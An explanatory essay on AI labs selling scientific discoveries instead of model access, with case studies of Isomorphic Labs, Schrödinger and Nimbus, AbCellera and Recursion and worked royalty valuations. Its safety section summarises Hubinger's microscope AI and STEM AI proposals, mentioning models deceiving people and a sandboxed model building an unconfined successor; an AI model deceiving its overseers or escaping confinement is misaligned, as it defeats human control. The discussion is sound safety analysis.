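# Selling scientific discoveries instead of model access as a revenue model for AI labs

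## What it means to sell discoveries and keep the model private

Most AI labs earn their money from model access, which means customers pay to use a model through an app, a subscription or a programming interface. A lab could instead keep its model private, use it to make discoveries, and sell them. Money earned this way is discovery revenue. The discovery might be a new material, a faster algorithm, a prediction about prices, or a drug candidate, which is a molecule that a company has chosen to develop but no regulator has yet approved as a medicine.

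Suppose two labs own the same model, which is good at designing molecules. One lab sells access. A drug company pays it every month, whether or not the model produces a useful molecule, and thousands of other customers pay for the same model, some of them for uses the lab never thought of. The other lab keeps the model private. Its own chemists run the model, pick a molecule, test it in a wet lab (a laboratory for physical experiments with cells, chemicals or materials) and offer it to the same drug company. If the molecule turns out to be useless, the second lab may earn nothing for its computing and lab work, while the first lab has already been paid. In return for that risk, the second lab gets a claim on a much larger sum if the molecule works, and control over who uses the model.

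Companies often sell both discoveries and access to their tools. Schrödinger, a US company that sells software for simulating molecules, also had 16 drug programmes eligible for royalties at the end of 2025. Anthropic, which relies on selling access to its Claude models for revenue, reported in *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) that it was working with six drug developers and had begun its own drug discovery. Ellis-Taitt (2026), in *AI Labs Are No Longer Just Selling Tools To Drug Developers*, treats this as a break with the previous year, when the labs sold tools to scientists and left drug development to others.

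### How a discovery earns money

The simplest arrangement is an outright sale. The buyer pays once for the finding and owes the lab nothing more, however valuable it becomes.

Under a licence, the lab keeps ownership of the finding and lets a partner develop it. In the drug industry, the partner usually pays in three ways. An upfront payment is due on signing, whatever happens later. A milestone payment is due only if the project reaches an agreed stage, such as the start of a trial or an approval. A royalty is a percentage of the product's sales. *Financial Terms in License Agreements* (Contreras, 2020), a chapter of a law textbook, cites a study of more than 1,000 biopharmaceutical licences signed between 1998 and 2018. The average upfront payment was $11.5 million and the largest was $240 million. In January 2025, Schrödinger received an upfront payment of $150 million from the Swiss drug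 company Novartis.

Upfront payments are valuable because the seller normally keeps them even if the product fails. Contreras describes how Myriad Genetics sold the European marketing rights to Flurizan, an Alzheimer's drug still in trials, to the Danish company Lundbeck for $100 million in 2008. Forty days later Myriad announced that the drug did not work, and Lundbeck could not get its money back.

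Press reports of such deals tend to lead with the headline value, which is the total paid if the project meets every milestone. This can be far more than the upfront payment. Huxiu's *AI公司竞相布局生命科学，但药物研发的赢家可能仍是大型制药企业* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business site, gives the example of AstraZeneca's agreement with the Chinese drug maker CSPC, which has a headline value of $5.33 billion but pays $110 million upfront, or about 2%. The rest depends on milestones that are mostly years away and that most molecules never reach.

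A lab can also put the discovery into a new company and take shares in it. The lab then earns money when the shares rise or somebody buys the company. MarketBeat reported from a February 2026 investor call that Schrödinger holds stakes in three drug companies, Nimbus, Ajax and Structure Therapeutics. Schrödinger also has claims to milestone payments and royalties.

Or the lab can turn the discovery into its own product. It then keeps all the sales revenue and pays for all the trials, including those for molecules that fail.

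The remaining option is for the lab to use the discovery secretly in its own business. A lab that finds a faster algorithm can cut its own computing bill, and a lab that can predict prices can trade on the predictions. The lab does not have to convince a buyer that the finding is real or describe it in a contract. The gain is limited, though, because an algorithm can save a lab only what it was going to spend, and a trading strategy can absorb only so much money before its own trades move the price.

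### What "unreleased" can mean

Strictly, an unreleased model is one that only its developer can use. People use "unreleased" more loosely, to cover three degrees of privacy.

In the most private version, researchers train a model and examine its internals to find out what it has learned, and nobody uses it to perform tasks. *Glyph* (2026) uses this technique to extract disease-linked concepts from a model trained on clinical data.

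More commonly, the lab's staff give the model problems, it produces designs, proofs or forecasts, and people decide which results to release outside the lab. The model sometimes works at length and uses tools, but it acts only for the lab that owns it.

In the loosest form of keeping a model private, the lab lets selected partners use it. Anthropic decided in 2026 not to make its model Claude Mythos Preview generally available, because of a large jump in its capabilities, and gave it to chosen partners for defensive work. In *Claude Mythos 5.2*, its page for a later model in the line, Anthropic still warns that general availability of models this capable "comes with risks". A partner who pays for a model on these terms is buying model access, so the income does not count as discovery revenue, even though the public cannot use the model.

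One model can operate at more than one of these degrees. Anthropic's own scientists used Mythos Preview and another model, Claude Opus 4.8, to design protein binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target and often serve as a starting point for drugs. According to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* (2026), the models succeeded against 14 of 15 targets, and 22% to 35% of individual designs bound, compared with a typical 10% to 15%. Anthropic presented this as a demonstration of how Claude can help life scientists, so the discovery helped to sell access.

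In most existing cases of discovery revenue, either the lab's staff run the model or the model is much narrower than a general assistant, like the molecule-design systems of Isomorphic Labs, Google's sister company for drug design. No lab appears to support itself with revenue from a frontier model (one at or near the most capable level of the day) that people only study. A lab could also keep a model private with funding from patient investors, governments or donors. For example, Isomorphic raised $5 billion in November 2026 with no drug on sale, according to Huxiu's *AI制药竞争转向干湿闭环* (2026).

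### Where the safety interest comes from

People who worry about advanced AI became interested in private models mostly for reasons other than revenue. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger (2019) described his understanding of the views of Olah, who then led a team at OpenAI working on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model. In Hubinger's account, Olah objected that safety researchers had simply accepted that somebody must build agents, meaning AI systems that take actions in the world, despite the dangers they saw in them.

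Olah's alternative was microscope AI. Researchers would train a model to predict some body of data, without letting it act. They would then use interpretability tools to find out what it had learned about the data, and people would act on that knowledge. Olah liked to explain the idea with Google Translate. People ordinarily use it for its translations, but these would hardly matter to a linguist using it as a microscope, who would have access to everything about language that the system had implicitly picked up in learning to translate.

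Olah thought this approach could probably never compete with agents, and he was counting mostly on other uses of interpretability. He had some hope for it if the machine-learning field turned away from agents and towards understanding its models, or if a leading group of developers was so far ahead, and had such good tools, that it could stay with microscopes for a while.

Olah was more optimistic about whether the tools could work at all. He expected models to become easier to read as they improved, up to roughly human level, because better models form crisper concepts. Beyond that level, he expected the concepts to stay crisp but become alien. This complicates selling what the tools reveal, because buyers pay for knowledge that people do not yet have, and some of that knowledge will presumably lie among the alien concepts. *The Story So Far*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recounts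 that by 2024 and 2025 methods that had worked on artificially simple models were failing on real language models, and that different teams mapping the same model reported different results.

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) judged each proposal on two criteria for alignment and two for competitiveness. The alignment criteria are whether the training objective is one we would want a model to pursue, and whether training really produces a model that pursues it. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead could use the training method without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system would do the jobs that people want advanced AI for, or in his phrase "fill the economic niches". A proposal for a safe system that can't do these jobs fails, because others will still build dangerous systems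 to do them.

Hubinger calls performance competitiveness perhaps the biggest uncertainty about microscope AI. Microscope AI cannot control a robot's fingers. It also cannot help with small decisions so numerous that hiring people to make them would cost too much, which rules out most of what customers now buy as model access. But some valuable work consists of a small number of high-quality decisions, and Hubinger gives the examples of running a company and doing AI research. Employing a human for such work costs little compared with what is at stake, so improving that human's understanding may be enough. Customers might even pay extra for a human decision-maker if that makes negotiation easier.

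In drug discovery, a microscope would help more with choosing a biological target than with searching for the molecule. Choosing a target, or which candidate to take into trials, is a rare and expensive decision, and a company could well pay for a better understanding of the disease. But many small decisions come before the large one. Huxiu describes AI systems for one difficult class of molecules that cut the number of candidates needing a physical test from tens of thousands to a few dozen. This is bulk generation and ranking, which a lab does by running a model.

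Hubinger's version also raises a safety difficulty, because the lab must check that the model only predicts and does not optimise, meaning that it does not search for actions that serve some goal. He doubts that the two can be cleanly separated. A model that can answer "what is the best action for agent A to take" must be doing something like optimisation, and a discovery business would want to ask similar questions.

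Hubinger's related proposal, STEM AI, lets the lab run the model but restricts what the model knows. The lab trains it only on abstract scientific, engineering and mathematical problems, and uses interpretability tools to check that it considers nothing else. A model with no detailed picture of human beings should be much worse at deceiving them. Hubinger sees this narrowness as a serious commercial limit, but one that may not matter, because problems such as protein folding or nanotechnology could bring economic gains that "easily surpass those from any other form of advanced AI".

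He also warns that a model confined to its sandbox might build another model that is not confined. He adds that because a STEM AI must not think about people, it cannot help make other AI systems safe, so it could speed up dangerous technology without speeding up the precautions.

Neither proposal is a business plan, and neither strictly requires secrecy, since a lab could sell access to a STEM AI as easily as to any other model. Discovery revenue is relevant to both because it would test performance competitiveness financially. If a lab could support itself from findings alone, it would show that at least one valuable niche does not require giving the public access to the model. How much safety comes with that depends on the model. The case for STEM AI rests on the model being ignorant of people, but Claude, which designed the protein binders, is a general model trained on a great deal of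 human writing, and keeping it private would not remove what it learned about them.

### Three questions for each case

Whether findings can support a lab depends on three things that vary a great deal from one field to another.

Whether a lab can own a discovery depends on what kind of discovery it is. A lab can patent a new molecule but not a theorem, and it owns a trading signal only while it keeps the signal secret. Patent law also limits the income from a patent. Contreras notes that US law forbids a patent holder to charge royalties after the patent expires or in places where it is not in force, which is one reason licensors often bundle patents with trade secrets.

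Some discoveries pay off much sooner than others. An algorithm can start saving money in the lab's own data centres almost at once. A drug usually takes about ten years to go from early discovery to a clinical result, by Huxiu's estimate, and AI shortens mainly the early part. Cell and animal experiments, human trials and regulatory review are still needed. A lab replaces its models every few months, so a molecule may not earn a royalty until the model that designed it is many generations out of date.

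From the 1970s, economists used a rule of thumb that a licensee should pay the owner of a discovery 25% of its expected profit. On a product with $1 billion in sales and a 16% profit margin, the owner would receive $40 million of the $160 million profit (a royalty of 4% of sales) and the licensee would keep $120 million. Robert Goldscheider, the rule's leading proponent, justified the split by arguing that the licensee does most of the development and takes most of the commercial risk. In 2011 a US federal appeals court rejected the rule as a way of calculating patent damages, calling it "fundamentally flawed", because a single percentage ignores how much a particular patent contributes to a particular product. Goldscheider's reasoning is easier to defend than the exact percentage, and better AI may strengthen it. If several labs can design good molecules, the price of molecules will fall,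 and whoever can test them and bring them to market will have bargaining power. Huxiu similarly expects large drug companies to benefit most from AI in medicine, because they hold unpublished trial data, including records of failures, know how to run trials, and can buy from several AI companies at once.

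## AlphaFold and Isomorphic Labs

Isomorphic Labs is among the best-funded companies trying to support themselves by selling discoveries from a private scientific model. Alphabet, Google's parent company, founded it in 2021 to design drugs with the technology behind AlphaFold, a series of models from Google's AI lab, Google DeepMind. Demis Hassabis runs both companies. DeepMind gave AlphaFold 2 away, but only Isomorphic can run the system it uses today, so the case also shows how a lab's publishing habits can change once it plans to sell discoveries made with its models.

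### From a free model to a private one

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Determining one shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence. In 2021 DeepMind published the code and, with the European Bioinformatics Institute, opened a free database of predicted structures. The database grew to more than 200 million proteins the following year. Hassabis and John Jumper, a DeepMind researcher, shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting protein structures.

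In May 2024 Isomorphic and DeepMind announced AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules (the type of compound in most pills). According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026), this let drug researchers map how a candidate medicine might bind to its target, the protein it is meant to act on.

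AlphaFold 3 was much closer to something Isomorphic could sell, and DeepMind and Isomorphic held more of it back. *Nature* published the paper without the code. Outside scientists could use a free server for non-commercial research, but it capped the number of predictions and offered only a fixed list of small molecules, so nobody could use it to try out a new drug.

Many scientists protested in an open letter to *Nature*. They argued that without the code they could not check the results or build on them, and that the journal had not followed its own policy on sharing code. DeepMind promised within days to release the code, and did so in November 2024 for non-commercial use only. Academics could also apply for the trained model, but drug companies still could not use it in their own work.

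In February 2026, Isomorphic published a technical report on its current system, the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE). The report gives results but not the method. Max Jaderberg, Isomorphic's president, told Scientific American that the models were "profoundly different" from other efforts. He attributed their performance to computing power, data and algorithms, but nearly every AI system depends on these, so they don't explain how Isomorphic's models differ.

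In *Alphabet-spinoff Isomorphic Labs raises $2.1 billion in quest to 'solve all disease'*, Buntz (2026) compares this progression with the wider AI industry, where openness tends to disappear as models become directly valuable commercially. The AlphaFold 3 server fits his description well because it excluded the use that competed most directly with Isomorphic's business.

### Why a structure is not yet a drug

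Suppose a chemist has an accurate picture of a protein that drives a cancer, with a small molecule in a pocket on its surface. The molecule may fit the pocket but bind too weakly to stay there. Even if it binds strongly, it may also bind to proteins the patient needs, damage the liver, or break down before it reaches the tumour. Only a human trial can show whether blocking the protein helps the patient, and most drugs that enter trials fail.

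IsoDDE helps mainly with the first of these problems. It estimates how tightly a compound will bind, so chemists can choose which compounds to make and test. According to an online encyclopedia entry, *Isomorphic Labs*, IsoDDE has also found previously unknown pockets on proteins from the amino acid sequence alone. A new pocket can be very valuable commercially, because a protein without a usable pocket is very hard to target with a small molecule.

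The technical report compares IsoDDE with older tools on three kinds of prediction:

- **Placing a small molecule in a protein.** A benchmark called Runs N' Poses tests whether a model can do this for pockets and molecules unlike those it trained on. On the hardest cases IsoDDE was right about 50% of the time and AlphaFold 3 about 23%.
- **Predicting how an antibody attaches to its target.** On a dataset called FoldBench, IsoDDE reached roughly 76% accuracy, against 48% for AlphaFold 3.
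- **Estimating how tightly a molecule binds.** IsoDDE's estimates had a correlation of 0.85 with laboratory measurements, where 1 would be a perfect match. FEP+, a physics-based simulation tool that Schrödinger sells and that the industry treats as a standard, managed 0.78.

Isomorphic produced all of these figures itself, and nobody outside the company can run IsoDDE to check them. Ramy Farid, Schrödinger's chief executive, complained that the report gave too little detail on how Isomorphic obtained the comparison with physics-based methods, and that this "could easily lead to incorrect conclusions", according to a news report on Patsnap Synapse. Farid has an interest in disputing the comparison, since his company sells the product that IsoDDE is supposed to have beaten. But he is right that a buyer would want more detail, such as how closely the test molecules resembled those in the training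 data.

Even if the figures are accurate, much work remains for the wet lab, because IsoDDE still gets about half of the hardest placements wrong. A model with a better benchmark score also does not always give skilled users better results. In CASP16, the 2024 round of the field's main blind test, the best entries in the section on pharmaceutical targets started from AlphaFold 2 predictions that were then inspected and adjusted by hand.

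### How long the lead lasts

AlphaFold 3 gives some idea of how long a private scientific model can stay ahead. The start-up Chai Discovery released a similar model, Chai-1, four months after the AlphaFold 3 paper. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released another, Boltz-1, two months after that, and let companies use it commercially. Both teams reported accuracy close to AlphaFold 3's on standard tests. Drug companies therefore already had a substitute by the time DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's code for non-commercial use.

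Buntz counted four freely available models that by May 2026 roughly matched AlphaFold 3 on standard tests with small molecules: Chai-1, OpenFold3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Boltz-2, which MIT developed with the drug company Recursion. Boltz-2 also estimates how tightly a molecule binds, so Isomorphic was not the only developer to go beyond predicting structures.

The copies had not matched AlphaFold 3 on every task. On one antibody test, Isomorphic reported that IsoDDE did 2.3 times as well as AlphaFold 3 and 19.8 times as well as Boltz-2. If both comparisons used the same cases, AlphaFold 3 still did more than eight times as well as Boltz-2 on that test, well over a year after AlphaFold 3 was published. I expect gaps like this where public data are scarce.

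IsoDDE should be harder to copy than AlphaFold 3. The AlphaFold 3 paper described the method in enough detail for others to rebuild the model without the code, whereas scientists trying to match IsoDDE are "left guessing", a phrase Buntz quotes from *Nature*. Diego del Alamo, a computational structural biologist, told *Scientific American* that Isomorphic had tried extensively to partner with industry and might have gained access to drug companies' private structures, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from extra data. If most of it does, a competitor with clever algorithms but only public data could stay behind for a long time.

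Gabriele Corso, one of the developers of Boltz, responded to the report by promising that the rest of the field would soon have a significantly better model. A blog post, *AI Can Now Design Drugs in Seconds*, guesses that Isomorphic has 18 to 24 months to turn its lead into clinical evidence. That is longer than it took to produce the first copies of AlphaFold 3, but far shorter than the roughly ten years it takes to develop a drug.

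Isomorphic can still make money from its lead after competitors build an equally good model, because a patent on a molecule normally lasts 20 years from filing. The lead has to last only until Isomorphic has found and patented good molecules. Competition would hurt more in the next round of deals, because a drug company with several suppliers of designs has less reason to pay any of them a high price. According to the same blog post, Eli Lilly, one of Isomorphic's partners, also works with Chai, and Pfizer works with Boltz.

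### What the partners pay for

Isomorphic has announced partnerships with four large drug companies. It announced the first two, with Eli Lilly and Novartis, in January 2024 and described them as potentially worth nearly $3 billion, excluding royalties (Isomorphic Labs, 2024).

Very little of that was certain. Lilly agreed to pay $45 million upfront for work on several targets, and up to $1.7 billion more if the work meets its milestones (Isomorphic Labs, 2024). Goodwin's *Isomorphic Labs Announces Strategic Multi-Target Research Collaboration with Novartis* (2024), a press release from Isomorphic's lawyers, gives the Novartis terms as $37.5 million upfront for three targets, a contribution to research costs, and up to $1.2 billion in milestone payments. Both companies would also pay royalties on any resulting drugs they sell. The two upfront payments total $82.5 million, just under 3% of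 the headline value.

Novartis's payment works out at $12.5 million per target, close to the $11.5 million average for a whole licence in the study that Contreras cites. This seems a respectable price, given that Isomorphic still had to find the molecules. Novartis was also satisfied enough to agree to add up to three more programmes on the same financial terms, which Isomorphic Labs (2025) announced in February 2025.

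Johnson & Johnson followed in January 2026, and in November 2026 Isomorphic signed a deal with Merck, the US company known as MSD outside North America. It covers small molecules against a single cancer target. According to Morningstar's *Merck, Isomorphic Labs Enter Strategic Research Collaboration* (2026), MSD supplies data, Isomorphic runs its engine on the data and delivers molecular designs, and MSD then handles the animal studies, human trials, manufacturing and sales. AiSeek's news summary, *Isomorphic Labs partners with MSD to apply AI-driven drug design to oncology* (2026), lists an upfront payment, milestone payments and royalties but gives no amounts.

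In these arrangements the drug company gets molecules, not the model, so the income counts as discovery revenue. But the partners agreed to the upfront payments before Isomorphic had discovered anything for them, so those payments reflect what a drug company will pay for a good chance of a discovery. Only milestone payments and royalties would reflect the value of the discoveries themselves.

The published terms for the Lilly and MSD deals do not specify who will own the patents. The payments suggest that the partner will hold the right to develop and sell each drug, while Isomorphic keeps its engine and a claim on the proceeds.

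Isomorphic has more control over the drugs it designs for itself, mainly for cancer and immune diseases. In *Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs has grand ambitions to 'solve all diseases' with AI* (Nolan, 2025), Colin Murdoch, then Isomorphic's president, described a plan to take these drugs into human trials. Nolan reports that the company aims to license them out after the early stages. By then Isomorphic would have paid for the trials, but it would have evidence from patients to show a buyer and could ask for much more upfront.

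### Revenue and losses

Isomorphic's UK accounts show that little of the headline value had arrived in the early years. Sifted's *DeepMind AI drug discovery spinout Isomorphic Labs quadruples R&D spend* (2024) reports that the company lost £17 million in 2022 and £60 million in 2023. Over the same period, its R&D spending rose from £12 million to £49 million and its staff from 43 to 71. It reported no turnover for 2023 and only $583,000 of operating income from the Lilly and Novartis deals, which it signed in the last quarter of that year.

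The gap between $583,000 and $82.5 million is probably due to timing, since a company paid in advance for research normally records the income gradually, as it does the work. Even the full $82.5 million, about £65 million at the time, is only slightly more than Isomorphic lost in 2023 alone.

The page *Isomorphic Labs Limited* on Endole, a company-data service, lists the company's 2024 turnover as unreported, but the balance sheet allows a rough estimate of its loss. Isomorphic raised £182 million that August by issuing shares to Alphabet, according to BioPharma Dive, yet its net assets rose by only £110 million over the year. If there were no other large changes in its capital, it lost around £70 million. The loss could be larger, because this calculation leaves out any part of it that came from paying staff in shares. Isomorphic's staff had grown to 125 by 2024.

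These accounts also understate what it cost to build the business. DeepMind developed AlphaFold 2 before Isomorphic existed, and Hassabis listed "access to massive computing power" among the things Isomorphic could offer Lilly. An independent start-up would have had to pay for both the model's development and the computing power.

### The first human trial

The next large payments depend on progress towards the clinic, which has been slower than Hassabis suggested. He had spoken of starting trials by the end of 2025, and in July of that year Murdoch told Nolan that the company was "getting very close". At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis gave the end of 2026 instead. He has since said he misspoke about the earlier date, and Jaderberg has denied any delays, according to Patsnap Synapse.

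The new date also looks doubtful. On 17 November 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, Isomorphic Labs (2026) still described its results as preclinical, meaning they came before any human testing, and its first programmes as heading "towards clinical trials". HedgeCo Insights' *Isomorphic Labs Raised $5 Billion in a Series C* (2026) reports that regulatory filings for the first cancer drug were in progress and that the company expected further news in 2027. As of early December 2026, Isomorphic had not announced that any patient had received one of its drugs.

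A one-year delay is short by the standards of drug development, but it is more awkward for a company whose main promise is speed. In 2024, Hassabis hoped to cut the discovery stage, which comes before preclinical testing, from an average of five years to two. Isomorphic is now five years old, so its first drugs have not obviously beaten the usual timetable, although it spent part of that time building the models. Later programmes will be a fairer test because they can use IsoDDE from the start.

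### Who pays in the meantime

Investors have funded Isomorphic during the wait. The venture firm Thrive Capital led a $600 million round in March 2025. Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced another $2.1 billion in May 2026, and the $5 billion round in November brought the total to $7.7 billion. That is about 93 times the upfront payments from Lilly and Novartis. Including the payments from Johnson & Johnson and MSD would lower the ratio, but unless those payments were enormous, the investment would still far exceed the upfront payments.

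The investors also can't be counting mainly on the milestones in those first two deals. *Alphabet spinoff Isomorphic Labs reportedly raising funding at up to $50B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reports the valuation under discussion, though Isomorphic has declined to disclose the final figure. If every project met every milestone, Lilly and Novartis would owe $2.9 billion, about 6% of a $50 billion valuation. The rest has to come from royalties, future deals and Isomorphic's own drugs.

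Few other labs could raise money on these terms. BioSpace's *AI-Fueled Isomorphic Bags $2.1B, the Second Largest Biotech Round Ever* notes that investors had been moving towards companies with more mature drugs, while Isomorphic had not disclosed any molecules. It attributes the exception to Alphabet's backing and a "DeepMind halo". DeepMind earned no licence fees from giving away AlphaFold 2, but doing so helped build the reputation that Isomorphic now uses to raise billions.

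Isomorphic also gives up relatively little by keeping IsoDDE private. The customers for access to a molecule-design engine would be drug companies and research groups, and many of the drug companies are potential partners anyway. A lab that kept a general frontier model private would turn away customers in almost every industry, and would have to cover training bills far larger than Isomorphic's research budget. Alphabet sells access to Gemini, its general model, while Isomorphic keeps IsoDDE private.

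The separation between specialised and general models may not last. In its November announcement, Isomorphic Labs said it combines its simulation models with "powerful proprietary agents" that reason over biological systems. It did not say which models those agents run on. If they run on a version of Gemini, part of Isomorphic's private discovery system already depends on a model whose development Alphabet pays for partly by selling access.

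## What earlier drug-discovery companies have earned

Isomorphic has not yet announced a human trial, so its accounts cannot show what a successful discovery earns. Several older companies with longer records used simulation software, automated laboratories or AI to look for drugs, and sold what they found to the same large drug companies that Isomorphic now deals with.

### From molecule to medicine

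A drug candidate first goes through preclinical tests in cells and animals, which show whether it is safe enough to try in people. The company then needs a regulator's permission to start human trials, which usually run in three phases. In the US, the regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which also decides after the trials whether the company may sell the drug.

| Stage | What researchers want to know | Chance of moving on | Average length | Average cost |
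|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Is it safe, and at what dose? (tens of people, often healthy) | 52% | 2.3 years | $25 million |
| Phase 2 | Does it seem to help patients? (up to a few hundred) | 29% | 3.6 years | $59 million |
| Phase 3 | Does the benefit hold up in a large trial? (hundreds or thousands) | 58% | 3.3 years | $255 million |
| Review | Do the benefits justify the risks? | 91% | 1.3 years | small by comparison |

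The chances of success and the phase lengths come from *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021), by the US trade association BIO and two data companies. Multiplying the chances together gives a candidate entering phase 1 about an 8% chance of reaching the market. Those that succeed take ten and a half years on average. Phase 2 has the lowest chance of success because it is usually the first real test of whether acting on the drug's target helps patients.

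Newer figures suggest that the wait is not getting shorter. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, says that development timelines in 2025 matched the longest of the past decade. The gaps between trials grew by three months, according to the summary of the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). IQVIA (2026), a company that runs trials and sells health data, puts the median time to enrol a trial's patients at more than 16 months.

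The costs in the table are averages per trial, in 2013 dollars, from *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry* (DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen, 2016). Revenue from an approved drug also has to cover the cost of the candidates that failed. Including that cost and the return investors could have earned elsewhere, the paper estimates $2.6 billion per approved drug. *Estimated Research and Development Investment Needed to Bring a New Medicine to Market* (Wouters, McKee and Luyten, 2020) used public filings, mostly from smaller companies, and found a median of about $1 billion.

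A seller that licenses out a molecule early gets a lower royalty, because the buyer takes on more of the cost and risk of developing it. Terms vary a lot, but royalties are roughly in the low to middle single digits for a molecule that has not entered trials, the high single digits or low teens around phases 1 and 2, and the mid-teens or more once a phase 2 trial has succeeded.

### What one candidate is worth

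Suppose a lab has a drug candidate about to enter phase 1, with an 8% chance of approval. If regulators approve the drug, it will sell $1 billion a year for ten years, starting ten years from now. The lab has licensed it to a drug company for a 5% royalty.

If the drug succeeds, the royalty is $50 million a year. Multiplying by the 8% chance gives an expected royalty of $4 million a year. That money is a long way off, and at a discount rate of 10% a dollar due in a year is worth only about 91 cents today. If each year's royalty arrives at the end of the year, the first payment comes 11 years from now and the last comes 20 years from now:

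$4 million × (1/1.1¹¹ + 1/1.1¹² + … + 1/1.1²⁰) ≈ $9.5 million

So the right to 5% of a possible blockbuster is worth about $9.5 million today, before any upfront or milestone payments.

Suppose the lab keeps the drug instead. It collects all the sales revenue and has perhaps half left after manufacturing, marketing and tax. The expected income is $40 million a year, worth about $95 million today. But the lab must also pay for the phase 1 trial, for phase 2 only if phase 1 succeeds, and for phase 3 only if both do. Using the costs and chances in the table, the expected cost of the trials is about $72 million in today's money. Owning the drug is then worth about $23 million, more than twice as much as the royalty.

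That advantage disappears if trial costs have risen as much as US prices, which are up roughly 40% since 2013. The bill would then be $100 million, and the lab would expect to lose money. The lab also needs far more cash than under the licence, where the drug company pays for the trials. They cost about $340 million at 2013 prices if the drug reaches phase 3, and there is a 92% chance that the lab never sells anything.

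A middle course is to pay for the first two phases and then sell. A candidate that has passed phase 2 has about a 52% chance of approval and is only about four years from sales. The same 5% royalty is then worth more than $100 million, about 11 times its value at the start of phase 1, and a buyer would normally pay a higher rate as well.

### Nimbus and the $4 billion pill

Nimbus Therapeutics, of Cambridge, Massachusetts, took this middle course more successfully than almost any other company. Schrödinger's Ramy Farid founded it in 2009 with a partner at the investment firm Atlas Venture, who told the story in LifeSciVC's *Takeda Acquires Nimbus’ Tyk2 Autoimmune Program* (2022). Schrödinger provided its physics-based software, not a trained AI model.

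The founders thought choosing targets was probably their most important decision. They scored hundreds of targets on the biological evidence and on whether Schrödinger's software would give them an advantage. One of their choices was TYK2, a protein that human genetics increasingly linked to autoimmune disease.

The first computer screen for a molecule to block the protein TYK2 was run in late 2011. TYK2 has three close relatives with very similar active sites, and blocking these relatives raised safety concerns. After several years, Nimbus switched from targeting the active site to targeting a part of the protein where the relatives differ more. The resulting pill, now called zasocitinib, was ready for human trials in late 2019. In November 2022 Nimbus announced good results from a phase 2 trial in psoriasis, a skin disease, and a month later it agreed to sell the programme to the Japanese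 drug company Takeda.

Takeda paid Nimbus $4 billion upfront, agreed to pay up to $2 billion more if the drug meets commercial milestones, and took on all further development, according to Goodwin (2022), the law firm that advised Nimbus. BioPharma Dive calls the deal one of the industry's most valuable single-drug acquisitions in years.

Takeda's bet looks good so far. Zasocitinib succeeded in two phase 3 trials in December 2025, and then in a direct comparison with Sotyktu, a similar pill from Bristol Myers Squibb. The comparison trial's principal investigator reports that after 16 weeks, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, against 13.9% on Sotyktu (Stein Gold, 2026, *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*). In September 2026 the FDA accepted Takeda's application for priority review, a faster track, according to Insider Monkey's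 *Takeda Pharmaceutical (TAK) Gets Priority Review. Can Zasocitinib Win in Psoriasis?*. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda looks to 2026 FDA filing for its Sotyktu rival zasocitinib* reports that Takeda thinks annual sales could peak at as much as $6 billion if regulators approve the drug for every disease the company is targeting. By selling the drug, Nimbus gave up most of that possible gain but avoided having to run phase 3.

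Schrödinger's share is more relevant to an AI lab, because Schrödinger supplied the computation. Schrödinger (2023) expected about $147 million in total from the upfront payment. That is 3.7% of the $4 billion, close to its 3.8% stake in Nimbus. Nearly all of the proceeds went to other investors, who had funded a decade of chemistry and trials.

Even so, it was a large sum for Schrödinger, which made a profit of $41 million in 2023 and would probably have lost around $100 million without it. In 2024 it lost $187 million. Schrödinger still earns much more from access to its software than from discoveries. In 2025, its software revenue was $199.5 million, while its drug-discovery revenue doubled from the year before to $56.4 million.

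### AbCellera's three good years

AbCellera, in Vancouver, finds antibodies for other companies. Its machines test large numbers of individual immune cells to find the few that make a useful antibody, and its software helps analyse the results. Partners pay research fees while AbCellera searches, then milestone payments and royalties if a drug results.

In early 2020 AbCellera searched the blood of a recovered COVID-19 patient for antibodies. Eli Lilly had one of them in human trials within about three months, and the FDA authorised it for emergency use that November. AbCellera therefore avoided most of the wait that makes royalties worth so little at the start. It received royalties of $198 million in 2020, according to AbCellera, followed by $327 million in 2021 and $443 million in 2022 (AbCellera, 2024). The three-year total was about $969 million, of which AbCellera paid out about $112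 million in royalty fees in 2021 and 2022.

AbCellera received no royalties in 2023 because its antibodies no longer seemed to work against new variants of the virus (Reevely, 2024, *AbCellera books US$146.4M net loss in 2023 as pandemic business dries up*). A patent could not protect this income, because nobody needed the product any more.

AbCellera's 2023 accounts show that the rest of its business earned $35.6 million in research fees and $1.5 million in milestone payments, against operating expenses of $275 million. The company had 203 programmes under contract with 46 partners, and 13 molecules had reached human trials. At the usual success rates, one of those 13 might eventually reach the market.

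AbCellera has since put more of its money into its own drugs. It lost $146 million in 2025 and still had about $655 million available in the spring of 2026 (AbCellera, 2026). The pandemic royalties have given it several years to find another successful drug, while most discovery companies have to raise the money for that from investors.

### Recursion and Exscientia

Recursion, in Salt Lake City, is closer to what people usually mean by an AI drug company. Its robots switch off genes in living cells or add compounds to the cells, then photograph what happens. AI models compare the images to find genes and compounds with related effects. Exscientia, in Oxford, used AI to design molecules. The two merged in November 2024, and Recursion (2024) announced that partners had by then paid them over $450 million, just over 2% of the more than $20 billion possible.

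Recursion's total from its partners had passed $500 million by February 2026. Roche and its subsidiary Genentech account for $216 million of that, and the French company Sanofi for $134 million (Recursion, 2026). Some of the money was for findings that were still far from producing a medicine. Roche and Genentech made two milestone payments of $30 million each for maps of what happens in brain cells when researchers switch off each gene in turn. Payments for progress on a molecule can be much smaller at this early stage. Sanofi's fifth milestone payment was $4 million.

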